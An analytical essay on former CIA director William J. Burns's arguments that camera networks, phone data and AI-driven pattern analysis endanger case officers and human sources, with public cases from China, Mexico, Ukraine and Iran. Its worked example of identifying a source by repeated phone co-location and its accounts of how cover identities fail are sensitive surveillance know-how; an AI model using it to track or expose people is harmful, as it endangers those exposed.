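# William J. Burns on AI-enabled surveillance and the future of human intelligence

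## Who Burns is and what he was talking about

William J. Burns directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main US foreign spy service, from March 2021 to January 2025. In testimony, speeches, interviews and a magazine essay, he argued that cameras, phones and the machine analysis of stored data have made it much harder, and more dangerous, for intelligence officers to meet the people who pass them secrets. He concluded that intelligence officers have to change their methods and that the CIA should use the same technologies itself, not that governments can do without human sources.

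### A diplomat in charge of spies

Burns was a diplomat for 33 years before he led the CIA. He took the entrance exam for the US diplomatic service in November 1979, a few days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, according to the hearing record that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online. He was ambassador to Jordan and later to Russia, and finished as Deputy Secretary of State, the State Department's second-ranking post. After retiring in 2014, he ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. He took over the CIA on 19 March 2021. According to INSA's *The Hon. William J. Burns*, he was the first career diplomat to hold the job.

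For most of his working life, Burns used intelligence that others collected. In *Statement for the Record*, Burns (2021) told the senators considering his nomination that CIA officers' "skill at collection and analysis" had often given him an edge as a negotiator. His claims about how useful a well-placed informant's report is to a negotiator therefore deserve more weight than his claims about running an informant under the eyes of a hostile security service, which he must mostly have learned about from the people who worked for him and from classified files. He did have one brief experience of training for the work. In NPR's *Transcript* of his exit interview, he described volunteering for the final exercise of a course for new officers, which ran from eight in the evening until six in the morning in the Virginia woods.

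According to *Additional Prehearing Questions for William J. Burns* (Burns, 2021), the CIA director is also the national manager for all thirteen US agencies and organisations that collect intelligence from people, responsible for keeping their methods uniform and their operations from interfering with each other. When Burns said that these methods had to change, he was speaking about all thirteen.

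### Case officers, sources and what each of them risks

Human intelligence (HUMINT) is information obtained from people. Some of it is collected openly, as when a government official interviews a traveller. Burns's argument concerns the clandestine part, in which a person, called a source, secretly agrees to report on their own government or organisation. A case officer is the intelligence service employee who recruits and meets the source.

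A case officer usually gets secrets through other people. The officer finds someone who has access to the information and might be willing to share it, gets to know them, works out what would persuade them (money, anger, conviction, a sick child), and eventually asks. If the person agrees, the relationship may last for years. The officer collects what the source has learned, explains what is wanted next, arranges payment, and keeps checking that the source is still honest and safe. Much of this is easiest face to face. The officer does it all under cover, which means using a false or partial identity, very often a desk job at an embassy, to explain being in the country. The methods for meeting and communicating without being noticed are called tradecraft.

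Every meeting between an intelligence officer and a source creates a link between two people who have no innocent reason to know each other. A state's counterintelligence service, whose job is to find foreign spies and their sources, can use that link to identify the source if it already suspects the officer, even without hearing what they said.

A case officer with diplomatic status who gets caught is normally expelled, but the source is usually a citizen of the country being spied on, has no immunity, and may face a long prison sentence or execution. In a 2023 lecture quoted by SpaceWar, a military news site, Burns spoke of officers "meeting sources who are risking their own safety to provide us information". An officer's mistake, even one as small as carrying the wrong phone, can therefore lead to the source's death.

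Technical collection is intelligence gathered by machines, such as intercepted calls and satellite images, and it can reach different information than human intelligence can. A satellite can count the missile launchers at a base, and an intercepted call may reveal what one general told another. Neither will necessarily reveal a leader's intentions, such as a decision not yet put in writing, but a person in the leader's circle might. In his written answers, Burns said the purpose of human operations was to surface "the truth and intent behind secrets". He also saw a need for technical collection. Asked how the CIA would give early warning of an Iranian nuclear weapon, Burns (2021), in *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for William J. Burns*, said such warning relies on both technical and human collection. The two also overlap in practice, since a human source may hand over a password or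 plant a listening device.

After collection, analysts combine what the collectors bring in with newspapers, trade data and other public material, and write a judgment for the president and other officials. They need never meet a source. Since 2015, the CIA has put analysts and operations staff together in units called mission centers, which makes it easy to confuse the two jobs when talking about artificial intelligence. They need to be considered separately because a language model that summarises ten thousand documents is useful to an analyst but does not by itself make meeting a source in a foreign capital any safer.

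### Ubiquitous technical surveillance

Burns borrowed the phrase at the centre of his argument, "ubiquitous technical surveillance". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used it in February 2021, in written questions to him before his confirmation hearing. The committee wrote that the CIA was working in a growing number of environments subject to such surveillance. It asked what he would do about this, since it might jeopardise the secrecy of the agency's operations.

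Ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) is the constant recording of people's movements, faces, communications and transactions by devices and networks, and the use of those records to identify and track them. In a July 2021 interview with NPR, the American public radio network, Burns described it more loosely as "basically what happens when you have smart cities" and a very capable Chinese intelligence service. A smart city is one whose streets, transport and services are full of networked cameras and sensors. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy group, defines UTS more broadly as a web of monitoring "from phones, cameras, and online activity", without specifying a country or kind of city.

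Both halves of the definition matter, because a camera is only a modest threat to a spy if nobody searches its footage. AI contributes mostly to the second half. Face recognition puts names to images, and pattern analysis searches large sets of records for regularities or coincidences that single out a person or a relationship. The word "ubiquitous" is stronger than the facts warrant, since the committee's phrase, "a growing number of environments," implies that the problem was smaller in others.

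Having a team physically follow someone is expensive because one target can tie up many watchers around the clock, so a security service has to choose whom to follow. The team also has to follow the target at the time, which gives a trained case officer a chance to detect it by taking a long, winding route across a city, and to call off the meeting if followers turn up. UTS removes both limits. Cameras and phone networks record everybody, so nobody has to pick the target beforehand, and the records can be stored until a suspicion arises. An officer can therefore be found out later even if nobody was following on the day. A commentary in Federal Times describes the result as an ability to track a person through airports, pharmacies, schools and toll roads "over multiple years, on multiple continents".

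9to5Mac, a technology site, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on how CIA case officers could once cross borders with a wallet full of aliases. Officers now face biometric border controls, which check the body as well as the passport, and the devices they carry and vehicles they drive keep reporting their location.

Hacking, which means breaking into a computer system to take or alter what is there, is also distinct from UTS, though it can feed it. A government that runs its own street cameras and border posts, and can order its phone companies to hand over records, can watch people on its own territory without hacking. Hacking helps it get records held abroad. The Washington Times (2021), reporting on the committee's questions, counted as part of UTS the masses of data China had taken from American government and private networks, which US officials said it was using to identify American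 spies. The newspaper's examples were the theft of federal employees' records in a breach that began in 2013 (the agency attacked was the Office of Personnel Management, which the article misnames) and the theft of health insurance records from the company Anthem. A personnel file or an insurance claim reveals little about espionage by itself, but comparing it with a border photograph may show that a supposed commercial attaché has an odd employment history.

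Face recognition makes foreign officers easier to follow. In the same article, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, added that the Chinese government could also use pattern detection to pick out Chinese nationals who might be working with Western services. Records of a source's own habits could therefore expose them even if the case officer is never spotted.

### What he said, and when

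Burns's main public statements on the subject while in office were these:

- 19 February 2021, written answers to the Senate: he promises to meet UTS with adapted tradecraft, "smarter technology" and better use of data.
- July 2021, NPR interview: he gives his plain definition of UTS and says that the CIA and the other US agencies must "transform our tradecraft".
- April 2022, Georgia Tech, Atlanta: he takes the subject to a university audience.
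- September 2022, Billington Cybersecurity Summit: he describes case officers under constant observation and rivals mining data with AI, as reported in ClearanceJobs' *CIA director says declassifying information can pay big dividends when done carefully* (2022).
- 1 July 2023, Ditchley Annual Lecture, England: Burns (2023), in *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, calls the change in tradecraft the most profound since the Cold War.
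- July 2023, Aspen Security Forum, Colorado: he says the CIA has made progress in building up human intelligence on China.
- 30 January 2024, Foreign Affairs: Burns (2024), in *Spycraft and Statecraft*, sets out the argument in essay form.

Most of Burns's argument was already in the first entry, the written answers he gave before he took the job. On page 4 he accepted the committee's premise about surveillance. On page 26, answering a separate question about how fast the CIA was adopting AI, he wrote that China was investing heavily in AI and machine learning to improve both its intelligence collection and its counterintelligence. He added, "I understand that CIA has devised an AI/ML strategy", which reads like a nominee passing on a briefing, so the worry about surveillance was probably also the agency's settled view before it was his. Concern about rivals' AI is older still, since the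 CIA was worried about Soviet work on it in 1964 (Mulligan 2026, *Espionage in Our AI Future*).

Few people noticed Burns's written answer on UTS at the time. His opening statement at the hearing named China, technology, people and partnerships as his priorities and did not mention the surveillance of officers. Walter Pincus, a veteran national security columnist, observed that press coverage had focused on China, Russia and technology, while the written answers covered the matters closest to CIA staff. But when he went through those answers for The Cipher Brief, he too skipped the one on UTS.

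Burns's public statements are also limited as evidence. He answered the committee's classified questions in a separate document, so any operational detail he gave is not in the public one. He also had reasons to speak publicly. He gave several media interviews, though his predecessor had given none, and in September 2024 he appeared with Richard Moore, the head of the British service MI6, at a Financial Times festival. The CIA (2024) published their conversation in full. In his exit interview, Burns said that public trust in institutions was low and that he thought it was important to explain what the agency does. He was also recruiting, and agreed when NPR's interviewer remarked in 2021 that she was hearing a recruitment pitch. A director who wants engineers and data scientists to apply has some motive to stress how much technology has changed the work. This motive is no reason to think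 he was wrong, but it does make his statements better evidence of what the CIA wanted the public to know than of how often surveillance had actually exposed a source.

### Since January 2025

In the exit interview, recorded in his last weeks in office, Burns said that the CIA had to "begin to revolutionize the practice of intelligence". He wanted better use of AI "for our analysts and our operations officers as well". He said analysts could use it to digest huge amounts of public and secret material, but gave no example for operations officers. In that passage he did not mention cameras, phones or the difficulty of meeting a source. NPR cut the sentences on AI from the shortened version it published. When asked what kept him awake at night, Burns named the risk to his officers but did not connect it to surveillance. The more concrete news was about money and organisation. The CIA had created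 mission centers for China and technology, appointed its first chief technology officer, and tripled its budget for work on China to about a fifth of its total.

Burns has added little of substance on surveillance and sources since he left office on 20 January 2025. His public appearances have mostly been about other subjects. *Former CIA Director William J. Burns to Keynote 2025 Hagel Lecture* (Steimer, 2025) announced that his April lecture at the University of Chicago would cover disruption in the American intelligence agencies and foreign leaders' responses to the United States. *U.S. Leadership in a Challenging World* (Miller and Burns, 2025), a podcast that September, was about American leadership.

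Burns came closest to returning to the subject in an interview of more than an hour on the magazine's podcast, released on 2 April 2026 (Foreign Affairs, 2026). According to an unofficial summary by Rosa Del Mar (2026), he argued that AI and large language models are becoming critical for clandestine operations as well as analysis, and that the agencies need closer partnerships with private companies to compete with China. He also wanted technical staff to be able to leave for industry and come back, and warned that mistrust among allies could reduce the sharing of human intelligence in particular. The wording is the summariser's, so it is weak evidence on fine points. If the summary is accurate, Burns now puts slightly more emphasis on AI as a tool for the people who run sources, which he mentioned only in passing in January 2025.

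## How cameras, phones and stored data expose spies

Burns and several former intelligence officers describe three ways that ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) can expose a spy. A security service can follow an officer in real time through cameras and the officer's phone, search years of stored records for coincidences, or notice that a false identity has no history behind it. In some public cases, phone records or cameras have exposed people who were secretly passing information. The CIA's worst loss of sources in recent decades, in China, is a weaker example because most accounts emphasise other causes.

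### Following an officer live

At Georgia Tech in April 2022, in *The Role of Intelligence at a Transformational Moment*, Burns (2022) asked students to imagine scrolling through Instagram on the way to class while a traffic-light camera catches their faces. For a student this is harmless. He then asked them to suppose they were on their way to meet a source in a foreign country, where getting caught could mean jail or worse for both of them. The officer may need the phone to reach the source, but it tracks the officer's every move. There are probably close to a hundred cameras within a couple of blocks. The data from the scrolling, he said, go "straight to the foreign government", which uses them to build a profile.

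A phone that is switched on keeps registering with nearby masts, so the phone company knows roughly where it is, and a government that controls the company can find out too. Cameras show who is carrying the phone and who is standing next to them. It is less certain that a foreign government could use Instagram data. The app belongs to an American company and China blocks it, so the government would have to buy or steal the data, or rely on what it can collect from the local network.

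Officers who leave their phones at home can still give themselves away. Duyane Norman, a former CIA station chief, and others cited in 9to5Mac's summary of a Wall Street Journal report say that having no electronic signature is itself a tip-off to a rival service. In a rare public estimate of the problem's scale, also cited in the summary, Dawn Meyerriecks, then the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, said in 2018 that local services in about 30 countries no longer bothered to follow CIA officers when they left work, because cameras and wireless networks covered them well enough. Those countries are a small minority of the world's nearly 200.

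### Searching years of old records

At the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in September 2022, Burns warned that rivals can mine years of old data and "discern patterns in our activities", according to Defense One's *Sharing Secrets Has Been 'Effective' Against Russia, But the Tactic Has Limits*. The article paraphrases him as saying that they would use AI and machine learning. ClearanceJobs reported the same point, so he very probably did say it.

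Burns did not mention AI in the surveillance passage of his Georgia Tech speech, which refers to a phone, cameras and a profile. Elsewhere in the speech, he described AI as a field in which China is a leader and as a tool the CIA uses on its own data. In his 2021 Senate answers, he paired ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) with "big data analytics" and discussed Chinese AI only in reply to a separate question. Neither the speech nor his answers on surveillance mention facial recognition by name, though a camera that catches a face implies it. It is reasonable to discuss surveillance without naming AI, because some of the most dangerous searches need little more than a large database and simple counting.

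An invented example shows how. Its numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real city. Suppose a security service holds the location records of 10 million phones and knows where a case officer was during several meetings. An unrelated phone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being near the officer at any given meeting. If those chances are independent, the expected number of unrelated phones that were near the officer at all of *k* meetings is

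$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^k$$

That gives 10,000 other phones after one meeting, 10 after two and 0.01 after three. If the source carries a phone, it is there every time, so after three meetings it is very probably the only one left, and nobody has had to listen to a call or recognise a face to find it.

Real movements are not independent. Someone who lives beside the café where the officer met the source in March will probably be there in April too, and embassy colleagues and commuters on the same line also turn up repeatedly. Suppose that 2,000 of the phones belong to people like these, each with a 1 in 5 chance of being near any given meeting. They account for 400 of the 10,000 matches at the first meeting, but 80 of them also match at the second and 16 at the third as well. The search now leaves the source among about 17 phones.

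The service may not know which of the officer's trips were meetings. If the officer made 30 trips and the service looks for phones that were near the officer on at least three of them, about 40 unrelated phones will qualify by chance, even if everyone moves independently.

So the simple calculation greatly overstates how certain the service would be. The source may still be found, because investigators can rule out the neighbours and embassy staff and then look into the remaining people one by one, which they could never do with 10,000. Meeting in a crowded station produces many more innocent matches than meeting in a quiet park at dawn. A source who switches the phone off drops out of this search but may turn up in a search for phones that go silent whenever the officer goes out.

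Landau (2025), in *The FBI's Dangerous Failure to Adapt to the Digital Age*, recounts that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, similarly caught a group of CIA informants in Beirut in 2011. It had obtained phone companies' call records and found small sets of people who communicated only with one another. Landau, a professor of cybersecurity at Tufts University, blames the CIA's tradecraft, since American forces had themselves used such methods in Iraq and Afghanistan. The case is good evidence for the mechanism Burns described, though the method Landau describes does not depend on AI.

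The phone search starts from a known officer, but pattern detection could find a source without one. In *China's Total Information Awareness*, Ashley Deeks (2018) warned of China "perhaps using machine learning and pattern detection to extract patterns of life", meaning people's daily routines. A service could look for changes in the habits of its own officials who have access to secrets.

Deeks was reasoning from press reports about Chinese face recognition, not from a known case, and her "perhaps" is warranted because people also change their habits for love affairs, illnesses and second jobs. If a service screened 100,000 officials and its software wrongly flagged one in a hundred, it would have 1,000 innocent people to investigate alongside a handful of real sources. That is a heavy burden, though some services may be willing to question that many people.

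### False identities with no history

An officer's cover can also fail before the officer has met anyone. The Wall Street Journal report calls the personal record that almost everyone leaves online "digital dust". 9to5Mac attributes the general argument to Burns, but it quotes him only from his confirmation hearing, where he said it had become "much more complicated to conduct traditional tradecraft". The details come from former officers.

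Norman gives the example of an officer who claims to work for another government agency or a private company. If the claim is true, the officer's phone should be at that office most days, and the officer should withdraw cash and pay for lunch by card nearby and appear on the cameras there. If these records are missing, that is evidence against the officer, and years of them are much harder to forge than a passport.

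Biometric border checks can expose false identities more directly. One retired Western intelligence officer estimated that he had used nine false identities in his career, with credit cards for each. A border system that stores faces or fingerprints can link two such identities once an officer has passed through it under both. An officer who always travels under their real name avoids this problem but still has to pass Norman's test.

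Stolen records can help an intelligence service check a cover story outside its own territory. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* describes China doing this. If that account is right, an officer can't avoid such checks just by meeting Chinese sources outside China.

### The losses in China

The best-known disaster of this period fits Burns's argument less well than one might expect. China killed at least a dozen CIA sources between the last weeks of 2010 and the end of 2012, according to The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants*, a reprint of New York Times reporting that drew on ten current and former officials. Three of the officials said that the Chinese shot one source in a government courtyard in front of his colleagues. Two put the total killed or imprisoned at 18 to 20. Later reports give higher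 numbers. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) reports that China executed dozens of suspected spies.

Investigators at the CIA and the FBI disagreed bitterly about the cause. Some suspected a traitor, and their search settled on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer whose arrest Goldman reported in *Ex-CIA Officer Suspected of Compromising Chinese Informants is Arrested*. Others believed that China had broken into the online system the CIA used to communicate with its sources. Foreign Policy's account of the stolen data supports this explanation and adds that Iran found the flaw first and probably shared it with Beijing. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that studies digital spying, later examined the system, and its *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) describes one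 of the CIA's covert websites as easily identified.

A third group blamed careless tradecraft. Some FBI agents became convinced that CIA officers in Beijing had too often taken the same routes to the same meeting points, which would have helped China's surveillance network identify their sources. Former officials also said that some officers met sources at a restaurant where Chinese intelligence had planted microphones and employed the waiters. The repeated routes are the same problem as in the phone example, but using waiters as spies doesn't require modern technology. The explanations are compatible, and some former officials think several are true.

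The losses are therefore weak evidence that cameras and pattern analysis were already defeating the CIA by 2010, because a traitor or an insecure website would have been just as deadly in a city without cameras. They do show how quickly one failure can destroy a network that took years to build.

In *Fireside Chat with William Burns* (2023), a CIA transcript from the Aspen Security Forum, the journalist Mary Louise Kelly asked Burns whether he had rebuilt after the CIA's losses in China. He answered, "Yeah. We've made progress", and said the agency was working hard to have strong human intelligence alongside its other methods. He gave no numbers and didn't say what had gone wrong, or whether the new sources were inside China or were Chinese officials whom the CIA meets elsewhere. If his answer is true, the CIA could still recruit against China even though surveillance there was much denser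 than in 2010. But a CIA director would be unlikely to say publicly that the rebuilding had failed.

### Criminals and commercial data

The most useful official document on ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS) is an audit of the FBI, which runs its own informants. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, examined how well the bureau protects its staff and operations. Its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) sorts the data that can expose them into five kinds: images and physical observation, signals from devices, financial records, travel records and online activity. It says that some people within the FBI and CIA regard the threat as "existential", and that commercially available technology has made it easier than ever for criminals and less sophisticated states to exploit this data.

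Its main case dates from 2018, when the FBI was pursuing the Mexican drug trafficker known as El Chapo. A hacker working for the cartel watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain a list of calls and the phone's location, and used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel then intimidated some potential sources and witnesses and killed others.

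In this case, a criminal gang followed almost exactly the chain Burns described at Georgia Tech, from an officer's phone to the cameras to the source. The evidence is not entirely firm. Someone connected to the cartel described how the hacker chose the official and used the phone number, the FBI supplied the part about the cameras, and the claim about the killings rests on the FBI agent handling the case. The public version has no names or documents that would let an outsider check it.

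In another case, the head of an organised crime family suspected an employee of informing. The boss checked the employee's call logs for numbers that might belong to law enforcement, and someone searched for one of them online. Neither step required advanced technology. The account of what happened next is redacted.

The audit contains less evidence on commercial data. It notes that companies sell profiles built from card transactions, with the names removed, and cites a 2015 finding by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that four transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90 per cent of the time. That supports the idea behind the phone example, that very few points can distinguish one person's trail from everyone else's. But it is a research result, and the readable parts of the audit describe no operation that purchased data exposed. On the public evidence,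 purchased data is therefore a likely threat, not yet a demonstrated one as criminals are. The section on the CIA's own experience, which might settle the matter, is entirely blacked out.

The auditors were unimpressed by the FBI's response. The bureau's counterintelligence staff had already studied in detail how UTS could affect a typical case. A later team of senior officials, set up to find weaknesses across the bureau, produced a one-page analysis that seemed to ignore most of the study's findings. The FBI replied that the page was only an outline. All staff must now take a 45-minute course every two years, which Landau considers woefully inadequate. Some exposures may therefore be due as much to agencies' slowness to adapt as to technology they cannot defeat. The concern has since spread to local police. *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance* (2025), written for them by MS-ISAC,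 an American cybersecurity network for state and local governments, covers phones, radios, social media and Bluetooth devices.

### What Chinese and Russian services can do

Recent evidence about China is much richer, though nearly all of it concerns police work rather than the hunt for spies. Fortune (2025) describes a farming family, the Yangs, whose train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and calls all go to the government. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to travel to Beijing about 20 times in the past few years to complain about local officials, and masked men have grabbed them, often before they could set off. The system works against people the authorities already know about, but finding an unknown source among millions is harder.

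A leak in 2026 showed how the police might go about that. A cybersecurity researcher who uses the name NetAskari found an unsecured platform for tracking foreigners, designed for the police in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that the platform held passport photographs, phone numbers and visa details for almost every foreign journalist based in Beijing around 2021. It recorded people's train carriages and seat numbers, took in pictures from the face-recognition gates at ski resorts, and could alert the police when a tagged journalist entered their area. It also drew network graphs of who knew whom, as in the phone example, but based on how often cameras caught people's faces together.

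The platform was a demonstration version filled with real data, and NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether or how the police used it. NetAskari told Zheng that the police no longer need to send two or three cars after a journalist. But Sophia Yan, a Telegraph correspondent who found herself in the files, recalls in Feinberg, Yan and Patja (2026), *Investigating the Investigators*, that people followed and harassed her even at a public tourist site before she left China in 2022. Her account suggests that the police hadn't stopped following journalists in person.

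The evidence about China's spy-catchers themselves is older and involves AI most explicitly. The Japan Times (2023) carried a New York Times report based on internal memos about meetings between Chinese intelligence officers and technology contractors during the pandemic. The officers complained that the cameras tracking foreign diplomats, military officers and spies in Beijing's embassy district fell short of their needs. They asked for an AI program that would produce instant dossiers on everyone of interest there and analyse their behaviour, using number plates, phone data, contacts and scores of cameras. This is close to what Burns warned of at Billington. The memos are evidence of what the service wanted, but not of how well the finished product worked.

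Purchasing records have a similar limit. They are good evidence of what Chinese authorities ordered and where, but not of how often a system picks out the right person. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which C4ADS, a Washington research group, used more than 300,000 of these records to examine digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong.

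Much less is public about Russia. In an academic paper on both countries, Cunliffe argues that technology has made street surveillance as serious a threat to recruiting and running sources as it was in the Cold War's "denied areas", closed states where Western officers could barely operate. Landau mentions that Russia has exploited cameras to help it target sites in Kyiv. That is evidence that Russia is skilled at using other people's cameras in wartime, but only indirect evidence of how well its counterintelligence can find a source in Moscow.

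## Burns's argument that human sources remain necessary and spying must change

Burns never set out his argument step by step. He made parts of it in his 2021 Senate answers, the Ditchley lecture and the Foreign Affairs essay. Put together, they come to five premises:

1. Policymakers need to know what rival leaders intend to do.
2. In China and Russia, autocrats with small circles of advisers hold that knowledge.
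3. Only humans can collect some secrets and carry out some clandestine operations.
4. Surveillance makes the old ways of meeting sources too dangerous.
5. The CIA can turn the same technology to its own use.

His conclusion is that the CIA must go on recruiting human sources, but with new tools and methods.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Even if only humans can collect some secrets, leaders' intentions may not be among them, though Burns plainly believed they were. Needing human sources also doesn't make it possible to run them safely. If technology could not protect a meeting in Beijing, the first four premises would leave the CIA needing sources it could not keep alive. The argument therefore depends on the fifth premise much more than the sentence or two Burns usually gave it would suggest.

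Hardly anyone disputes that policymakers need to know their rivals' intentions. The point about small circles is also sound, but such circles contain few people to recruit. Burns wrote in Foreign Affairs that they make insight into leaders' intentions "both more important and more difficult than ever". "Too dangerous" is stronger than his own wording on surveillance. At Ditchley, he called operating under constant surveillance "a very risky business", and the cases of exposure through phones and cameras support that. This weaker claim is enough to show that methods must change.

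### Whether intercepts can reveal intentions

Burns wrote in the essay that technology had "revolutionized" human operations, rejecting predictions that signals intelligence, the interception of communications, would make human spying irrelevant. He didn't explain what intercepts would miss.

The case for intercepts is strong, because a leader who wants to act has to give orders. The Intercept (2022) reported that several former US intelligence officials thought intercepts had worked this way before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They doubted that the United States could read Putin's own communications, but as he issued orders, more and more officials had to know and to tell others, whose messages could be intercepted.

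*The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that Ukraine's border guards overheard the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus in February 2022. He told Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, that his men were in place and would soon be in Kyiv. If Burns meant that only human sources can reveal intentions, he was wrong, because the guards learned this without meeting a source.

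The best reply is that orders come late and in pieces. By December 2021 the Americans and British had a reasonably clear picture of the war plan but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. In January the CIA was still reporting that he had not decided, according to officials cited by The Intercept. France's ambassador in Kyiv recalled that the French had the same information about the troops but differed in their "analysis of what was in Putin's head". A source close enough to Putin might have settled the question months earlier.

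### The warning of Russia's invasion

Burns cited the invasion warning as a success both at Ditchley and in the essay, but he did not say in either that a human source had provided it.

The public evidence suggests that the intelligence came mostly from technical collection. The Guardian found that much of the key intelligence came from satellite images and intercepts. Two people pointed to communications from the Russian general staff's Main Operations Directorate, where officers draft war plans. "No human source detected," said one person who had seen the material.

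There are hints that a human source also contributed. The journalist Bob Woodward has written of one in the Kremlin. The CIA had recruited such a source before: in 2017 it smuggled out of Russia a man who had worked for Putin's foreign policy chief and had passed it secrets for years. According to the BBC's *Ukraine*, the intelligence in London came from both GCHQ, which intercepts communications, and MI6, which runs human sources. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, a monograph on US intelligence sharing over Ukraine, describes how the Biden administration had to weigh its aims against the risk of compromising sources and methods. Officials had good reason to hide the mix of human and technical sources, and they would have hidden any human source most carefully.

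The Guardian's reporters concluded that human sources probably supplied supporting evidence and not the core of the warning, which seems the best estimate available. A human source may also have made an intercept possible, and the transcript might not show it. Even so, the warning is weak support for the claim that some secrets need a human collector.

The Americans' mistakes about Ukraine better support Burns's argument that human sources remain necessary. They and the British expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly. One US intelligence official said they had relied too much on Russia's own estimates of its forces, in a system that rewards exaggeration. They lacked a Russian general on the payroll who could tell them, "I haven't written an honest report in my entire career". Intercepts can pick up the reports officers send to Moscow but may not reveal that they are false. The official was explaining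 a failure after the event, though, and a candid general would have corrected only part of it, because the Americans, like the Russians, also underestimated the Ukrainians.

Putin's secrecy shows how hard it would have been to recruit the right person. Sergei Lavrov, his foreign minister, and Dmitry Peskov, his spokesman, did not know the plan, according to two Russian insiders. Dmitry Kozak, who handled Ukraine for Putin, did not fully grasp that an invasion was coming until three days before it began. A source in any of their offices could have reported in good faith that there would be no war.

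One human source, a Ukrainian banker named Denys Kireev who had contacts in the Russian elite, told the head of Ukraine's military intelligence that Russia had decided to invade, and when and from which direction. This is the kind of knowledge Burns had in mind, but it came only hours before the attack. A human source can explain what a leader intends to do, but someone still has to judge whether the source is lying. Ukraine's security service believed that Kireev was really working for Moscow, and he died in a shooting a few days later when its officers tried to detain him.

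If the Americans did have few well-placed sources, surveillance may not be the only reason. A former official told The Intercept that in early 2021 Burns sought a temporary halt to some high-risk operations against Russia, to give the new administration a chance to reset relations. The CIA categorically denied this.

Burns himself openly gathered evidence of Putin's intentions. In Moscow in November 2021 he spoke to Putin by phone and met his top security officials three times. Biden then asked whether he thought Putin would invade, and Burns said yes. His judgement was right, and no source had to risk anything for it. The episode is evidence for the value of talking to people, which includes more than recruiting them in secret.

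### When the other side owns the cameras

At Ditchley, Burns said that big data and camera networks could "be made to work for us, and against our rivals". The CIA can use data to identify foreign intelligence officers or study a possible recruit, and it can do much of that from home or from allied territory. His argument for human sources, however, depends on protecting secret meetings in a rival's own city, which is harder because the host state controls both the cameras and the stored records.

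Events in Iran are the best reply to this objection. A joint US-Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on 28 February 2026. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been hacked for years and were sending encrypted images to servers in Israel (The News, *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei*, 2026). The cameras are thought to belong to the system Iran uses to pursue protesters (The Times of Israel, *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, 2026). One of them showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park. According to Lawfare's summary, the Israelis had also deeply penetrated the mobile phone networks, which helped them confirm that Khamenei's meeting on the morning of the strike was going ahead. They used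 AI to analyse the mass of data (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israel hacked Tehran’s traffic cameras to track Khamenei*).

All of these accounts draw on the same Financial Times report. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* cites the Associated Press, whose two sources were also anonymous. If the reports are right, others can watch through a state's own cameras.

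But hiding a meeting is harder than finding a man. A case officer who could see the host country's camera feeds might choose a better route or notice a waiting team, but would still appear in the stored footage. To remove the officer, the CIA would have to alter the footage, phone records and border photographs without anyone noticing. Iran's networks may also be easier to enter than China's. The Tehran operation even counts slightly against Burns's claim about human collectors, because hacked machines supplied details of a leader's routine that a spy service might once have had to bribe a driver to learn.

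Another possible answer for Burns was to have a foreign partner hold the meeting. In the essay he valued the CIA's partners partly for "their capacity to operate more easily in many places than the agency can". An officer from a friendly service may attract less attention than an American, but that officer then takes on the risk, and the source is in as much danger as before.

Foreign Affairs' *Spy vs. AI* describes large opportunities for American intelligence and adversaries who use similar advances to uncover its operations. The technology can help the CIA, but the argument depends mainly on whether it helps enough to offset what it does for the Chinese security services on their own streets. The public evidence doesn't settle that question.

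### An interested witness

Burns led what he called "at our core a human intelligence service". He had a budget to defend and officers to recruit, so it is unsurprising that he thought human intelligence indispensable. This somewhat weakens his unqualified statement at Ditchley that "there will always be secrets we need a human to collect", particularly as he offered no example with it.

Burns's stake in defending human spying as CIA director weakens his argument less than it might seem to. He had used intelligence for decades as a diplomat, when he had no spy service to protect. He also volunteered that the CIA's central work had become much harder, an awkward admission for its director. Most of his premises can be checked without relying on his word, for example against the evidence from Ukraine.

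Others support Burns's argument, but some of them have a similar background or address a narrower question. Mulligan, a researcher and former CIA case officer, argues that human intelligence still matters. Dover writes in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that language models "do not yet replace the art of handling", meaning the management of a source. This leaves open whether governments need the source at all.

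Burns's stake as CIA director matters most where he vouched for the agency's results. In the CIA transcript of his September 2024 appearance with Richard Moore, he said the agency's ability to navigate smart cities and biometric data still allowed it to be "a very successful human intelligence service". He may have been right, but outsiders have no independent evidence of it.

### What the CIA did about it

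In February 2021, Burns promised the Senate a "multi-pronged, integrated, comprehensive approach" to surveillance. Besides improving tradecraft and technology, he planned to exchange information with other US agencies and allies about how adversaries exploit the data they collect. His plans gave few details and, at least in the unclassified version, no targets or dates.

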